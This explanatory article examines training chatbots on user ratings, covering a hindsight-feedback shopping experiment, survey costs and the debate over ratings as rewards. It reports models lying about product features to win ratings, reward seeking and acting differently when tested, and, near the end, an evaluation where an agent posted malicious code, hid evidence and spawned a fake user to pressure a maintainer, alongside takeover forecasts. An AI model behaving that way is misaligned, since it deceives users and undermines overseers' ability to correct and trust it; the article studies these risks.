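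A more capable model may also recognise when it is being tested. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn a high reward and acts accordingly. A reward-seeking model might solve a programming task honestly because it expects a grader to catch cheating. Passing the check would then reveal little about what the model would do when it expects no grader.

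### Asking again after the outcome

Many errors in ratings come from asking too early. Someone who has just chosen a television on a chatbot's advice can only guess whether it will suit them, and the chatbot can improve its rating by making them too optimistic. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a remedy they call hindsight feedback, which is to ask for the rating after the person knows the outcome.

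In the main test, a shopper chose among three products with hidden features. The shopper had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask a chatbot that saw the full specifications. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1. A suitable product scored the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable one scored 1.

Llama-3.1-70B simulated the shopper and the outcome of the purchase, then compared the chatbot's replies, because waiting for thousands of real purchases would be slow. One set of chatbots was trained on comparisons made just after the choice, and the other on comparisons made after the simulated shopper had learned whether the product met the requirement. Each set used 10,000 comparisons per task.

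When trained on immediate feedback, Llama-2-7B learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Its ratings were almost perfect, at 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average value of users' choices fell to −0.71. With hindsight feedback, its ratings were lower, at 0.41, but the average value of users' choices was 0.18.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with versions of a newer model, Llama-3-8B.

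| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating just after choosing (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test on immediate ratings would have found practically no difference between the two chatbots.

The simulated outcomes don't have to be very accurate. Suppose the honest answer "none of these has 8K" gets a rating of 3, while a lie gets 5 from a shopper who believes it and 1 from a shopper who has found out. Even if the simulator wrongly reports an 8K screen 20% of the time, the lie gets only 1.8 on average. The method can tolerate these errors because the simulator isn't given the chatbot's sales pitch, so a more persuasive lie doesn't change the simulated outcome. When Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes itself,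 less accurately, the choices were still worth 0.12.

How long to wait depends on when the consequences arrive. Suppose each step is worth between 0 and 1 and counts 90% as much as the step before. Ten steps of hindsight then leave up to 3.1 of a possible 10 points uncounted, and thirty steps leave up to about 0.4. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of events. In their simulated shop, one hidden fact determined almost the whole outcome, which isn't true of career advice. Real people tested the finished chatbots but didn't supply the training feedback.

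Surveying real users later avoids simulation errors, but it is slow and requires many responses. Suppose 70% of users are satisfied with an answer a month after receiving it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-percentage-point improvement between versions, a company would need about 8,000 survey responses for each version. If one person in ten responds, it would have to send about 80,000 invitations per version. In the same month, a company with a five-hour training cycle could produce more than 140 newer versions.

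Companies have reason to use delayed feedback mainly to check faster signals. OpenAI didn't explain how it would measure the long-term satisfaction it promised to weight heavily after the GPT-4o update. Han and colleagues could predict several signals besides hearts, but caution that retention can be much harder to model. Delayed feedback also brings back the incentive that MONA removes.

### Whether reactions should be a reward at all

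After the GPT-4o update, some commentators argued that companies should use thumbs ratings to assess models but never to train them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* makes the related criticism that the system had learned to please customers immediately instead of helping them. The newsletter Interconnects suggests, much as Shapira and colleagues do, that the problem may come from having the same person write the prompt and judge the answer.

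*Former OpenAI Researcher Warns of Covert Sycophancy* (2026) quotes former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler's worry that a model told not to flatter might learn "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious." This counts against training on ratings and correcting the flattery afterwards, though it isn't an argument for using ratings only in assessment.

Companies reply that ratings contain information they can't get elsewhere. Han and colleagues point out that expert annotators follow guidelines that may not reflect what everyday users care about. OpenAI defended its experiments even after withdrawing the update. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that more comprehensive reward signals produce better models, although "each one has its quirks". OpenAI also believes a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

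The reported gains are weaker evidence of benefit to users than they seem. Meta's 28% increase was in hearts, the signal it trained on, while its measures of helpfulness and safety got worse. Cursor's gains in kept edits have the same weakness to a lesser degree, since a programmer has to keep working with the code. Neither company has published evidence that users were better off months later.

Using ratings only for assessment would greatly reduce the optimisation pressure but not eliminate it. Choosing one of ten versions by their ratings passes at most 3.3 bits of information ($\log_2 10$) from users to the model, a tiny amount compared with training on a million reactions. That choice could still select a version that flatters users, and the release of the GPT-4o update shows that this risk is real.

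For general chatbots, the critics of using user feedback as a direct reward have the better case, because users often can't check the answer and many of them like being agreed with. Ratings are still useful there for finding failures and choosing examples for annotators to examine. The case for a direct reward is stronger in products like code completion, where users soon find out whether a suggestion works, as long as the company also tracks measures it doesn't train on.

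### Models that learn to game their graders

Paul Christiano, who helped invent training on human feedback, gave a much broader warning in Toronto in November 2026. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, an article for Forbes Australia, quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Field, the concern is that this kind of training rewards a model for scoring highly rather than for helping, and that increasingly complex systems are learning to game the grading.

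Christiano's example came from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. A Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge, but a human maintainer stood in its way. The agent hid evidence of its actions and created a second agent, which posed as a user and argued that the request was reasonable. An agent that can impersonate a satisfied user could also corrupt the feedback a company uses to correct it.

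In another lecture, Christiano said that AI systems can detect when someone is testing them and already adjust to what they predict the evaluator wants (reported in Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If so, even a measure kept out of training may overstate how well a model usually behaves. Real outcomes, such as whether a flight was booked, are harder for the model to fake than an impression of good behaviour.

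The takeover forecast is Christiano's judgment about far more capable systems, and a chatbot that says "bye" too often is not evidence for it. According to the summary of the interview in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he thinks fixing reward hacks and building better graders should help for the next few generations of models. But he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.
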